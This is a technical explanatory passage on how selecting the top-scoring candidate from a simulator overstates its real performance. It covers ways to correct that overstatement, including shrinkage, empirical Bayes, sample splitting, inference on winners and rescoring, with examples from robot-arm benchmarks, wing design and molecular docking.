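A simulator can rank designs well but predict their performance badly. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) gives an example from October 2026. The benchmark is a detailed simulation of an SO-101, a 3D-printed robot arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150, moving household objects around a table. Hickok ran five policies in the simulation and on the real arm, with the same 45 arrangements of objects. Four are learned policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The fifth is an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code to control the arm and uses one of the learned policies,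 Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The two rankings are identical, although the simulated scores were too high for every policy. The winner's score was too high by 20 points and the five policies' scores by an average of 21, so there is no sign of selection bias, only of systematic bias. Hickok traced some of the systematic bias to physical differences between the simulated and real objects. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily. Many of the larger objects were also 10 to 30% smaller in the simulation than in reality.

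Subtracting 21 points from every score would leave the ranking unchanged and remove the average bias, but GR00T would still be overrated by 10 points and MolmoAct2 underrated by 12. Hickok recommends reading the simulated success rates as upper bounds and trusting only the comparisons.

The order of the bottom three policies is also uncertain, because they succeeded 11, 8 and 7 times out of 45 on the real arm, and one or two different outcomes could have changed it. More importantly, the five policies are very different. Their real success rates have a standard deviation of about 22 points, while the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of about 10. Roughly half the variance of those errors could be chance from running only 45 episodes per policy, which would leave about 7 points of lasting error. If a designer used this simulation to choose among versions of one policy whose true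 success rates had a standard deviation of only 3 points, and the lasting error was still 7 points, λ would be about 0.16 and most of the winner's lead would be error. The errors might be smaller, since similar policies would probably share many of them, but we can't tell from the five-policy test.

Developers of other robot simulators have also reported good agreement with reality. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, found an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real success over seven tasks and five types of policy. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.84. A correlation does not change if every simulated score is 20 points too high, so these figures are evidence about how scores compare with each other, not about whether the scores themselves are accurate. The agreement may also not hold under new conditions. Hickok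 cites a study with 1,115 real trials in which the ranking from SIMPLER, an earlier simulator that had seemed to rank policies well, agreed only weakly with the real ranking.

### How much a better correlation is worth

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, define a screen's predictive validity as the correlation between its output and the outcome that matters. They distinguish this from reliability, the agreement between repeated measurements. A simulator without random noise is perfectly reliable, but model error can still give it low predictive validity.

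In the normal model the correlation between score and true performance, $\rho$, is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The real gain from choosing the best of $n$ candidates then simplifies to

$$\text{real gain} = \rho\, m_n\, \sigma.$$

The gain is proportional to the correlation, but it depends on the number of candidates only through $m_n$, which grows very slowly. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the gain by 20%. To get the same increase by scoring more candidates, a designer who scores 1,000 would need to score about 12,000, and one who scores a million would need to score over 200 million.

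Scannell and Bosley reach a similar conclusion for drug discovery, where the aim is to find a few rare successes. They calculated what share of the candidates that pass a screen would truly succeed, for different correlations and numbers of candidates screened. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased this share more than screening ten times as many candidates did, and in some cases it offset a hundredfold change in the number screened. When the correlation was very low, screening more candidates barely helped.

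Several mediocre screens used in a row did much worse than one good screen. If one candidate in ten is good and each screen passes the top tenth, a single screen with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome requires 14 candidates for each good one found. Three screens in a row, with correlations of 0.6 with the outcome and with each other, require 70, and a larger share of the candidates they pass are failures.

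Scannell and Bosley use this to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though screening became far cheaper and faster. They suggest that the industry ran out of diseases for which it had good laboratory models and moved on to ones where its models predict human results less well. They calculate that a small fall in predictive validity would cancel the gains in speed, but they do not show that such a fall occurred, because companies rarely measure these correlations.

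A difference of 0.1 in correlation is hard to measure. With 30 randomly chosen designs and a true correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.09, so a team could easily miss an improvement that would help as much as a tenfold larger search. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take nearly 300 tests. Finding out which of two simulators is better usually takes fewer tests if the team scores the same tested designs with both, because an unusual design then affects both correlations.

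## Shrinking the winning score to a realistic forecast

A team that has measured its simulator's error can forecast true performance by combining the winning design's score with a prior, which describes what the team would expect of a candidate before simulating it. In the wing example, the prior is a normal distribution with mean $\mu=25$ and standard deviation $\sigma=2$.

Let the score be $s = t + \eta + e$, where $t$ is true performance, $\eta$ is the systematic bias and $e$ is an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $t$ given the score is proportional to

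$$\exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{(s-\eta-t)^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $t$, so this is a normal distribution, and its mean is the value of $t$ at which the exponent is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(t-\mu)/\sigma^2=(s-\eta-t)/\tau^2$. The solution is the posterior mean, which Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give in an equivalent form:

$$\hat t = \mu + \lambda\,(s-\eta-\mu).$$

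The team subtracts the systematic bias from the score, works out how far the result is from the average candidate, and keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of that distance. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of $\tau\sqrt{\lambda}$.

The best of 1,000 wings scores 34.2 on average. With no systematic bias and $\lambda$ equal to one half, the forecast is $25+0.5\times 9.2=29.6$, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The wing's true performance has a 95% chance of being between 26.8 and 32.4, a range that excludes its score.

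### Why the forecast needs no further correction for the number of candidates

Although the formula does not contain $n$, 29.6 is the average true performance of the highest-scoring of 1,000 wings. A wider search tends to produce a higher winning score, so the number of candidates already affects the forecast through the score. If the team also subtracted the average overstatement of 4.6 points, it would forecast 25.0, the performance of an average wing.

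The general proof takes two lines. Let $S$ be the complete list of scores, let $\hat t_i = E[t_i \mid S]$ be the posterior mean of candidate $i$, and let $k$ be the candidate with the highest posterior mean. Once the team has the scores, $k$ is fixed, so

$$E[t_k - \hat t_k \mid S] = \hat t_k - \hat t_k = 0.$$

The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every possible list of scores, and so also on average. The proof does not assume normal distributions, but it needs the prior and the error model to be right, because otherwise the team's $\hat t_k$ would not equal the true conditional average.

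Choosing by posterior mean also gives the best true performance on average. If another rule picks candidate $j$ from the same scores, the expected difference in true performance is $E[\hat t_k-\hat t_j]$, which cannot be negative because $k$ has the highest posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that sets out both proofs, notes that Smith and Winkler did not explicitly address this second result.

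The team knows only the scores, so it needs a forecast that is right on average for a given score, which the posterior mean provides. A raw score is instead right on average for a given wing. For the truly best of 1,000 wings, true performance and raw score both average 31.5, while the forecast averages only 28.2. Shrinkage therefore underrates that wing, but the team doesn't know which one it is.

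The same reasoning applies to a search that steers toward simulator error, if the prior and the error model describe every design the search could reach. In the linear example with 38 variables, the gradient search ended at a score of 42.4. The formula gives $25+0.5\times17.4=33.7$, which is the correct average.

García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, describes the traditional view that Bayesian methods are immune to selection because they already condition on the data, but adds that this is not clear-cut. A team can lose the immunity by estimating the prior from candidates that someone has already selected. Suppose a colleague scores 1,000 wings and gives the team only the top three, whose scores average more than 33. If the team treats that as the average for all wings, it will shrink the winning score toward 33 instead of 25 and remove very little of the overstatement.

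### When shrinkage changes the choice

Shrinkage can change the ranking only when scores differ in reliability or candidates have different priors. Suppose one wing scores 34 in the usual simulator, with $\tau=2$, and another scores 31 in a more accurate one, with $\tau=0.5$.

| | Wing scored by the usual simulator | Wing scored by the more accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 34 | 31 |
| $\tau$ | 2 | 0.5 |
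| $\lambda$ | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Forecast | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| Standard deviation of the forecast | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The team should build the wing that scored 31, which has about a 78% chance of being the better one. The other wing would have needed to score 36.3 to have the same forecast.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a web essay, gives a similar example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labelled 50, which is exact. Each of the other nine has a noisy label, equal to the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. These labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best, but all nine contain 45 coins.

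### Learning the prior from the candidates

Another reader of the essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the candidates themselves. Berman and colleagues tested a version that sets $\mu$ to the average of all the estimates. It sets $\sigma^2$ to the variance of the estimates minus the variance of their errors, or to zero if the result is negative.

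In the box example, the nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The difference between two rolls has a variance of 66.5, so the estimate of $\sigma^2$ is $71.5 - 66.5 = 5.0$ and $\lambda$ is only 0.07. The forecast for the box labelled 60 is then 49.4 coins, slightly below the certain 50, so the method gives the correct choice. The forecast is still 4.4 coins too high, mostly because the nine labels happened to be too high on average, and nine boxes are too few for such errors to cancel out.

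A large search gives a much better estimate of $\lambda$. If the team knows that $\tau$ is 2, the scores of 1,000 wings give $\lambda$ with a standard error of about 0.02. With only ten wings, about one search in eight produces scores that vary less than expected from the errors alone. In that case, the method sets $\lambda$ to zero and forecasts the same performance for every wing.

A team cannot estimate $\tau$ from the scores alone and needs real tests. Empirical Bayes methods usually rely on the standard error of each average, which in an online experiment comes from the variation between visitors. But a flow simulation that returns the same number every time has a standard error of zero, so a team that used this as $\tau$ would get $\lambda=1$ and no shrinkage.

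A hierarchical Bayes model gives $\mu$ and $\sigma$ their own prior distributions and averages over the values that fit the scores. This makes the forecast appropriately less certain when there are few candidates. Smith and Winkler use such a model, which shrinks forecasts toward a weighted average of the team's initial guess and the average score, giving the guess less weight as the number of candidates grows. However, the team has to specify more distributions.

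Tweedie's formula avoids choosing a shape for the prior. Herbert Robbins reported it in 1956, and Bradley Efron applied it to selection in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). For independent normal errors with standard deviation $\tau$ and no systematic bias, it is

$$E[t\mid s] = s + \tau^2\,\frac{d}{ds}\log p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the density of scores among all candidates. If the density falls steeply at a score, many more candidates lie just below that score than just above it. A candidate with that score is then more likely to have risen from below through a positive error than to have dropped from above through a negative one, so the formula lowers its forecast. When the scores are normal, the derivative is $-(s-\mu)/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$, and the formula reduces to $\mu+\lambda(s-\mu)$.

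To use the formula, a team must know $\tau$ and have enough scores to estimate the slope of the density. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes how geneticists do this for the estimated effects of many genetic variants. They divide the range of estimates into bins of equal width and estimate the density from the number in each bin. Estimating the density is easy in the middle of the range but difficult at the top, where the winner is, because most bins there contain one candidate or none.

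### When the prior or the error model is wrong

Engineers may disagree about $\mu$, the quality of an average wing. Raising $\mu$ by one point raises the forecast by $1-\lambda$, which is half a point in the wing example. Disagreement about $\lambda$ matters more, because each change of 0.1 moves the winner's forecast by 0.9 points. The team can also check how far the prior would have to change to alter the decision. Between the wings that scored 34 and 31, the one that scored 31 keeps the higher forecast unless $\mu$ is above 27.6 or $\sigma$ is above 2.7.

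Using the raw score does not avoid the problem, because it amounts to assuming that $\lambda$ is 1. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* discusses why choosing by posterior mean avoids disappointment even with a very wide prior, when it is almost the same as choosing the top scorer. The guarantee holds only if the true values vary as widely as the prior assumes, in which case the errors hardly matter. People's priors tend to be wider than the real spread, so some overstatement usually remains. A team that used 0.7 for $\lambda$ instead of 0.5 would forecast 31.4 for the best of 1,000 wings, which is 1.8 points too high.

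Another comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that shrinkage only produces new estimates, so the same problem should recur. The proof rules this out if the prior and error model are correct. If the team has to estimate them, the objection is partly right. An error in a single $\lambda$ applied to every wing cannot favor one wing over another, though it still distorts the forecast. But if the team estimates $\tau$ separately for each type of wing from a few tests, it will tend to choose a type whose $\tau$ it underestimated.

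#### Correlated errors

When candidates share errors, using the total error variance shrinks the winner's lead too much. Suppose the 1,000 wings share half of their error variance. The winner then scores 7.9 points above the average, and 5.3 points of this lead are real. The correct factor for the lead is $4/(4+2)$, or two thirds, because only the unshared half of the error can affect the ranking. A factor of one half would make the forecast 1.3 points too low.

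The shared error also acts like a systematic bias specific to that search, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The team can estimate it by testing a few randomly chosen wings from the search, or by comparing the average score with a known average performance for such wings.

#### Tails that are not normal

If a few candidates are truly exceptional, a normal prior will shrink them too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) addresses this in business experiments by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor, drawn from a common distribution. The resulting prior has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the model shrinks extreme results by a smaller fraction.

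The shape of the prior matters. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) examined the selection of neighborhoods by how well children from poor families there do later in life. In simulations based on estimates for the 50 largest commuting zones in the United States, empirical Bayes with a normal prior reduced the overstatement but did not eliminate it. They explain that this correction works when the normal prior matches the distribution of true effects, but not in general.

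Heavy tails in the simulator's error require the opposite adjustment, which is to shrink extreme scores more. Suppose again that an artifact adds 15 points to the score of one wing in 10,000. The table compares the normal formula with the posterior mean for a team that knows about the artifacts.

| Score | Forecast with normal errors | Forecast that allows for artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
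| 36 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| 38 | 31.5 | 25.9 |
| 40 | 32.5 | 25.1 |
| 44 | 34.5 | 27.0 |

The forecast that allows for artifacts is highest for wings that score about 35.5. The team would therefore build a wing with about that score from its search of a million wings. That wing truly achieves about 30, compared with 28.5 for the top scorer.

This works only if the team knows that artifacts exist and roughly how common they are, but ordinary accuracy checks would probably miss them. Tweedie's formula doesn't help, because it assumes normal errors and so treats a cluster of very high scores as a cluster of very good wings. At a score of 40 it would forecast 39.9, almost 15 points too high.

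#### Designs with no comparison class

Shrinkage treats the candidates as exchangeable, meaning that the team has no reason to expect more from one than from another before seeing the scores. Zhao, Lee and Barnes (2010), in *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings*, warn that empirical Bayes shrinkage can give erratic and misleading results when groups truly differ. If one family of wings averages 30 and the rest average 25, a wing from the better family that scores 34 should have a forecast of 32, halfway to its own family's average, not 29.5, halfway to the average of the rest. The team can fix this by shrinking each score toward its family's average, or toward an average predicted from design features such as sweep.

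An entirely new type of wing has no family average to shrink toward, and the simulator is also likely to be less accurate for it. Suppose $\tau$ is 4 for the new type, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.2. A score of 34 then gives a forecast of 26.8 if the team assumes that such wings average 25, and 30.8 if it assumes 30. Most of the forecast comes from an assumption that nobody can check without building some of the wings. The team can therefore justify only a wide range as its forecast, and it would learn more from a real test than from further work on the prior.

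### Methods that need no prior

Some methods correct the winner's estimate without assuming anything about how true performance varies among candidates. Most come from statistics, where the estimates are averages of noisy observations.

#### Sample splitting

An analyst can split the data, using one part to choose the winner and the other to estimate its value. If the errors in the two parts are independent, the choice does not depend on the errors in the second part, so the second estimate is unbiased for the chosen candidate.

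Splitting the data makes the choice less reliable because the analyst selects an option using only half of it. Suppose two options truly differ by one standard error of their measured difference when all the data are used. A formula from Berman and colleagues gives a 16% chance of picking the worse option with all the data and a 24% chance with half. Cross-fitting uses the data more fully by swapping the roles of the two halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the two estimates, though the halves may select different winners.

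With a noisy simulator, a designer can avoid this loss by using all the runs to choose a design and then rerunning only the winner. If noise and model error again contribute equally to the error variance, the top-scoring wing of 1,000 scores 34.2 in its first run and 31.9 on average in later runs, while its true performance averages 29.6. The rerun removes the 2.3 points of overstatement caused by noise but not the 2.3 points caused by model error.

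#### Bootstrap correction

The bootstrap estimates the overstatement by repeating the selection on resampled data. The analyst draws a new data set at random from the original observations, with replacement, and finds the winner in it. That candidate's value in the new data minus its value in the original data is one estimate of the overstatement. The analyst repeats this many times and subtracts the average of these estimates from the original winner's value.

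The method undercorrects when candidates are nearly tied. Two equally good options will usually have different estimates by chance, and the bootstrap treats that difference as real, so it simulates an easier choice than the one the analyst faced. With two equally good options and normal errors, the overstatement averages 0.56 standard deviations, but the correction averages only 0.40. Modified versions address this by drawing smaller samples or by treating close estimates as ties, but Berman and colleagues found that the results of these versions depended considerably on the settings. Some versions overcorrected.

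#### The Optimizer's Information Criterion

In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) calculate the bias with a formula instead of by resampling. They consider a decision whose cost depends on a random quantity, such as customer demand. The analyst knows the cost function exactly but has only $n$ independent observations of the random quantity. A decision that minimizes the average cost over those observations will look cheaper than it is.

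For example, suppose the cost is the squared difference between a chosen number and a random quantity with variance $v$. The best choice for $n$ observations is their average. Its expected cost is $v(1-1/n)$ on the same data and $v(1+1/n)$ on new data, so the correction for the bias is $2v/n$. The criterion uses the derivatives of the cost function to extend this correction to many other optimization problems, and it removes the part of the bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

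Unlike cross-validation, the criterion requires solving the optimization problem only once. Leaving out one observation at a time requires $n$ more solutions. Dividing the data into five parts requires only five, but makes the decision look worse than it is because each solution uses less data. Iyengar and colleagues used the criterion to set how cautious the optimizer should be in a 40-asset portfolio problem with 100 observations. The criterion identified the best setting, while the raw average understated the cost and five-part cross-validation overstated it.

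The criterion suits a business operations simulator whose only uncertainty is in its inputs. In wing design, the flow simulation is the equivalent of the cost function, and the criterion would treat that simulation as exact.

#### Inference on winners

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey note that a winning score must be higher than the runner-up's, so the winning wing's score follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. They estimate the wing's true value as the value that would make the observed score the median of this distribution. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true values are.

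The size of the correction depends on the winner's lead. The table gives it for independent errors, in standard deviations of the error.

| Lead over the runner-up | Amount subtracted from the winning score |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 |

The correction leaves a clear winner's score unchanged, but when the lead is narrow, the correction is huge and the confidence interval is extremely wide. This is a serious limitation for large searches, where leads tend to be narrow. Among 1,000 wings, the winner leads the runner-up by only about 0.4 standard deviations of the error on average.

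An alternative, which Andrews and colleagues call projection, uses intervals wide enough to cover all the candidates at once. For 1,000 independent candidates, a 95% interval must extend 4.05 standard deviations on either side of each score, instead of the usual 1.96. The winning wing's interval would be 34.2 plus or minus 8.1 points, which includes its true performance but is too wide to be very useful. Their hybrid method uses the projection interval to limit how wide the other interval can become. In simulations based on their applications, the hybrid intervals were typically shorter than either of the other two kinds.

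They also applied their methods to an experiment on charitable giving, in which different groups of potential donors received different offers to match their donations. The corrected estimates for the best offer were below the conventional confidence interval.

#### Which methods correct model error

A method can correct only the errors that its data reveal, and repeated runs do not reveal model error.

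| Method | What it needs | Does it correct model error? |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | The average and spread of true performance, and $\tau$ | Yes, if $\tau$ comes from real tests |
| Sample splitting | Two sets of runs with independent noise | No |
| Bootstrap correction | Noisy observations to resample | No |
| Optimizer's Information Criterion | An exact cost function and real data on the random inputs | No |
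| Inference on winners | The size of the errors and their correlations | Only if these come from real tests |

Andrews and colleagues wrote about sampling error, which an analyst can estimate from the data. A designer could use a $\tau$ from wind-tunnel tests in their method, but would then have to assume that model errors behave like independent normal draws, or know how they are correlated. Sample splitting and the bootstrap would leave the winning score essentially unchanged for a simulator with almost no random noise, such as the flow simulation in *WingBench*.

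### When correcting the forecast hurts the decision

Removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable. *Valuing Winners* shows that this can leave a firm unable to tell whether a new option is better than its existing one. Suppose a new design measures 2.5 standard errors better than the existing one, enough to pass the usual threshold of 1.96. If the team had kept half of its data for evaluation, the same improvement would be only 1.8 standard errors on that half, and the team might reject a better design.

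Berman and colleagues compared the methods in simulated experiments with two options and between 20 and 100 observations in total. Cross-fitting generally gave the least biased forecast of the winner when the options were equally good or moderately different. When the difference was large, the uncorrected estimate did best. They recommend using the uncorrected estimates to choose the option whenever the options differ.

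The pattern was similar in simulations based on a commercial testing platform, where 82% of the options had no effect. With few options, cross-fitting gave the least bias and empirical Bayes shrinkage gave the smallest average squared error. Choosing by the uncorrected estimates again gave the lowest regret.

The case for choosing by posterior mean still holds when scores differ in reliability. The simulated experiments gave each option the same number of observations, so the estimates were about equally reliable and shrinkage was unlikely to change the ranking. The practical lesson is to use all the data for the choice and correct the forecast separately. If its scores are equally reliable, a team can choose the top scorer and then shrink that score without ending up with a worse design.

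Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) point out in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that correcting the forecast after a poor choice cannot improve the choice. They change the optimization itself, which in their case selects rules for assigning treatments to people. Their method looks for rules that have a high predicted benefit and are also likely to pass a significance test on data the optimizer has not used. The rule most likely to pass stays close to the existing one, and moving toward a higher predicted benefit makes passing less likely. A designer faces a similar choice between a modest change to a proven wing, which a few tests could confirm, and a radical change with a higher forecast, which would be harder to verify.

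## Rescoring the leading designs with other simulators

Before paying for a real test, a designer can score the winning wing with a second simulator. Because the second simulator wasn't used to select the wing, its score is inflated only to the extent that its errors resemble the first simulator's.

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the two simulators' errors for the same wing. Suppose both are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, and that their correlation is $\rho$. Then

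$$e_2 = \rho\,e_1 + u,$$

where $u$ is independent of $e_1$. Choosing by the first score favors wings with a high $e_1$ but has no effect on $u$, which still averages zero. The second simulator therefore overstates the winner by $\rho$ times as much as the first does. If its errors have a different standard deviation $\tau_2$, the factor is $\rho\,\tau_2/\tau$.

For the best of 1,000 wings, the first simulator overstates performance by 4.6 points. With $\rho=0.6$, the second overstates it by about 2.7. The winner scores 34.2 in the first simulator and 32.3 in the second, but its true performance is 29.6. A designer who sees the score fall by nearly 2 points may conclude that the problem is solved, although most of the overstatement remains. The same factor applies to the gradient search with 38 variables, where a second simulator with $\rho=0.6$ would still overstate performance by 5.2 points.

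The designer can't calculate $\rho$ from the two sets of scores alone. The scores in this example have a correlation of 0.8, which is higher than $\rho$ because real differences between wings affect both scores. Two simulators with independent errors of 1 point would also produce a correlation of 0.8, but the second score would then be right on average. To tell these cases apart, the designer has to run both simulators on wings with known true performance and correlate the errors. Thirty randomly chosen wings would give an estimate of $\rho$ with a standard error of about 0.12, which makes the winner's forecast uncertain by about half a point.

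### Choosing again by the second score

All this assumes that the designer uses the second simulator only to evaluate a wing already chosen. A designer who instead rescores a shortlist and builds the wing with the highest new score selects for errors in the second simulator as well as the first. The table compares the two procedures for 1,000 wings and a shortlist of 20.

| Wing chosen | $\rho$ | Its second score | Its true performance | Overstatement in the second score |
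|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first score | 0 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 0 |
| Highest first score | 0.6 | 32.3 | 29.6 | 2.7 |
| Highest second score on the shortlist | 0 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 3.0 |
| Highest second score on the shortlist | 0.6 | 34.0 | 29.6 | 4.4 |

If the two simulators' errors are independent, choosing again by the second score gives a wing that is half a point better, but makes that score an unreliable forecast of the wing's performance. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho=0.6$, the wing is hardly any better, and the second score is almost as inflated as the first.

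The designer would do better to combine the scores. If the two simulators are equally accurate, the posterior mean depends only on the average of the two scores, whose error variance is $\tau^2(1+\rho)/2$. With $\rho=0.6$ this variance is 3.2 instead of 4, so $\lambda$ rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The wing with the best average score out of 1,000 has an average of 33.7, which shrinks to a forecast of 29.8, equal to its true performance.

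Each additional simulator of the same kind helps less than the last, because averaging $k$ of them leaves an error variance of $\tau^2\left(\rho+(1-\rho)/k\right)$. With $\rho=0.6$, the overstatement of the best average score is 3.9 points with two simulators and 3.6 with three, and it can't fall below 3.1 no matter how many the designer adds.

*HEDGEHOG* (Ryabchenko, Gurevich and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for AI models that propose new drug molecules. It requires a molecule to pass three docking programs, but the three are related. Smina and GNINA come from similar frameworks, and Matcha finds its own positions for the molecule but then uses GNINA to refine and rank them. The researchers show examples of chemically implausible molecules that score well even on the average of all three. Before docking a molecule, HEDGEHOG therefore checks its chemistry and whether a chemist could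 make it.

### Using disagreement to find artifacts

A second simulator is much more useful against artifacts, which come from a flaw in the first one. Suppose again that an artifact adds 15 points to the first score of one wing in 10,000, and that the second simulator lacks this flaw. For ordinary wings with $\rho=0.6$, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the designer can discard every wing whose first score is more than 6 points above its second. In a search of a million wings, this removes practically all the artifacts and only about 3% of the best ordinary wings. The winner's true performance then rises from 28.5 to nearly 31.9, the figure for a search without artifacts.

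This rule uses the second score only to reject wings, and the first score still ranks the rest. It fails when both simulators share a flaw. If one artifact in a hundred gets a falsely high score from both, a search of a million wings will contain one such wing on average, and such a wing will rank first in about half of all searches.

Chemists already rescore docked molecules for this reason. *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations* recommends rescoring molecules with an independent method. *PockLigGPT*, which presents a model that generates molecules, optimizes them with the docking program AutoDock Vina and rechecks them with another, Glide, to reduce the risk of reporting molecules that score well only because of flaws in Vina's scoring.

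Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking*, tested such a filter in the laboratory. According to *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a Practical Fragments blog post about the paper, they developed it by using FACTS to rescore the molecules that chemists had already tested from the AmpC screen of 1.7 billion. FACTS treats the surrounding water as a continuous substance instead of simulating each water molecule. When they plotted the new scores against the original ones, most of the true inhibitors fell in a single cluster. Of the 268 molecules outside it, 262 showed no activity.

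The researchers already knew those test results when they examined the plot, so a test on new molecules was more important. They chose 128 untested, high-scoring molecules from the same screen, including 39 that the filter flagged as likely artifacts. None of the 39 detectably inhibited the enzyme, while 51 of the other 89 (57%) did. Nineteen of those 51 had a $K_i$ below 50 micromolar. AmpC is prone to false positives from molecules that clump together, so the researchers checked the ten strongest inhibitors for clumping and found it in only one.

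If the flagged molecules had been as good as the others, finding 0 hits out of 39 would have been practically impossible. Their true hit rate could still be up to about 9%. The filter also does not remove ordinary errors, since 38 of the 89 molecules that passed did not inhibit the enzyme.

Wu and colleagues tried two other filters that take more computing time than FACTS. GBMV, like FACTS, treats water as a continuous substance. Absolute binding free energy perturbation (AB-FEP) estimates binding strength from detailed simulations that gradually switch off the molecule's interactions with its surroundings.

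| Filter | Artifacts found | True binders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS | 39 | 0 |
| AB-FEP | 37 | 0 |
| GBMV | at most 24 | 9 |

The researchers likely used FACTS to pick the 39, which would have given it an advantage in this comparison. Even so, the result for GBMV is a reason not to assume that a slower method filters better.

FACTS did flag some true binders on other proteins. The researchers applied it to earlier screens in which chemists had tested between 32 and 537 molecules, and it flagged 7 to 19% of the top-scoring molecules. For six proteins, none of the flagged molecules was a strong binder, but for each of three others, one was. This error rate is low, but a chemist looking for the single best molecule could still miss it. Testing a few flagged candidates as well can reduce this risk.

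The choice of filter should depend on where the errors come from. For the σ2 receptor, nearly all the top 100 molecules were in the wrong tautomer. Rescoring with a new energy formula could easily repeat the mistake if the chemist uses the same wrong structure, so the second calculation should also prepare the molecule differently. Practical Fragments notes that the researchers had tested their filter only on molecules from the DOCK program.

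### Rescoring to find the best candidates

Finding artifacts is easier than improving the ranking of the remaining candidates. *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens* (Sindt, Bret and Rognan, 2025) compares eight rescoring methods on ten lists of molecules that chemists had docked and tested. The methods ranged from simple scoring formulas and machine learning to quantum mechanics. The most sophisticated ones usually predicted best, but none reliably separated binders from inactive molecules across all the tests. Adjusting the molecules' positions before rescoring slightly improved the physics-based methods but worsened the simple formulas and machine-learning methods.

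Co-folding models seem like a more promising second opinion. These neural networks predict the joint structure of a protein and a molecule from the protein's sequence and the molecule's chemical formula. Unlike docking programs, they do not need the chemist to supply the protein's structure. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They had 489 usable crystal structures that were not in the models' training data. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for docking.

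Boltz-2 also predicts binding strength. For 202 Mac1 molecules with measured strengths, its predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the measurements, compared with about 0.23 for docking. Most of the predictions were too optimistic, and the average error was 1.6 kilocalories per mole. A straight-line correction reduced the average error to 0.7, not much better than the 0.93 from predicting the average strength for every molecule.

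The researchers then used AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 to rescore molecules from the three large docking screens against AmpC, σ2 and D4. AlphaFold 3 does not predict binding strength, so they used its confidence in the molecule's position as the score. The table shows how often each method scores a randomly chosen binder better than a randomly chosen non-binder. Guessing would give 50%.

| Protein | Molecules tested | Binders | Docking | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 3 |
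|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpC | 1,293 | 247 | 76.5% | 68.1% | 60.5% |
| σ2 | 506 | 201 | 78.8% | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| D4 | 541 | 205 | about 71% | about 71% | 46.4% |

Boltz-2 was better than docking on one protein, worse on another and about equal on the third. AlphaFold 3 was worse than docking on all three, even though it had been much better at placing the Mac1 molecules. Docking is about 10,000 times faster than co-folding.

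In the wing example, we would expect a second simulator to do better than this. Among the top 0.1% of wings by first score, the first score's correlation with true performance is only 0.25. An equally accurate second simulator would have a correlation of 0.59 in that group if its errors were independent of the first's, and 0.39 if $\rho$ were 0.6. So a rescorer as accurate as docking should beat it on a list that contains only top docking scores.

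The three lists differ because the chemists deliberately included molecules with mediocre and poor docking scores. This wider range of scores improves docking's results in the table. Kim and colleagues also point out that the lists were chosen using docking, which they call arguably unfair to co-folding. The table therefore does not settle whether Boltz-2 could improve the order of the top 1,000 molecules from a new screen. It does show that a chemist should not replace the docking score with AlphaFold 3's confidence.

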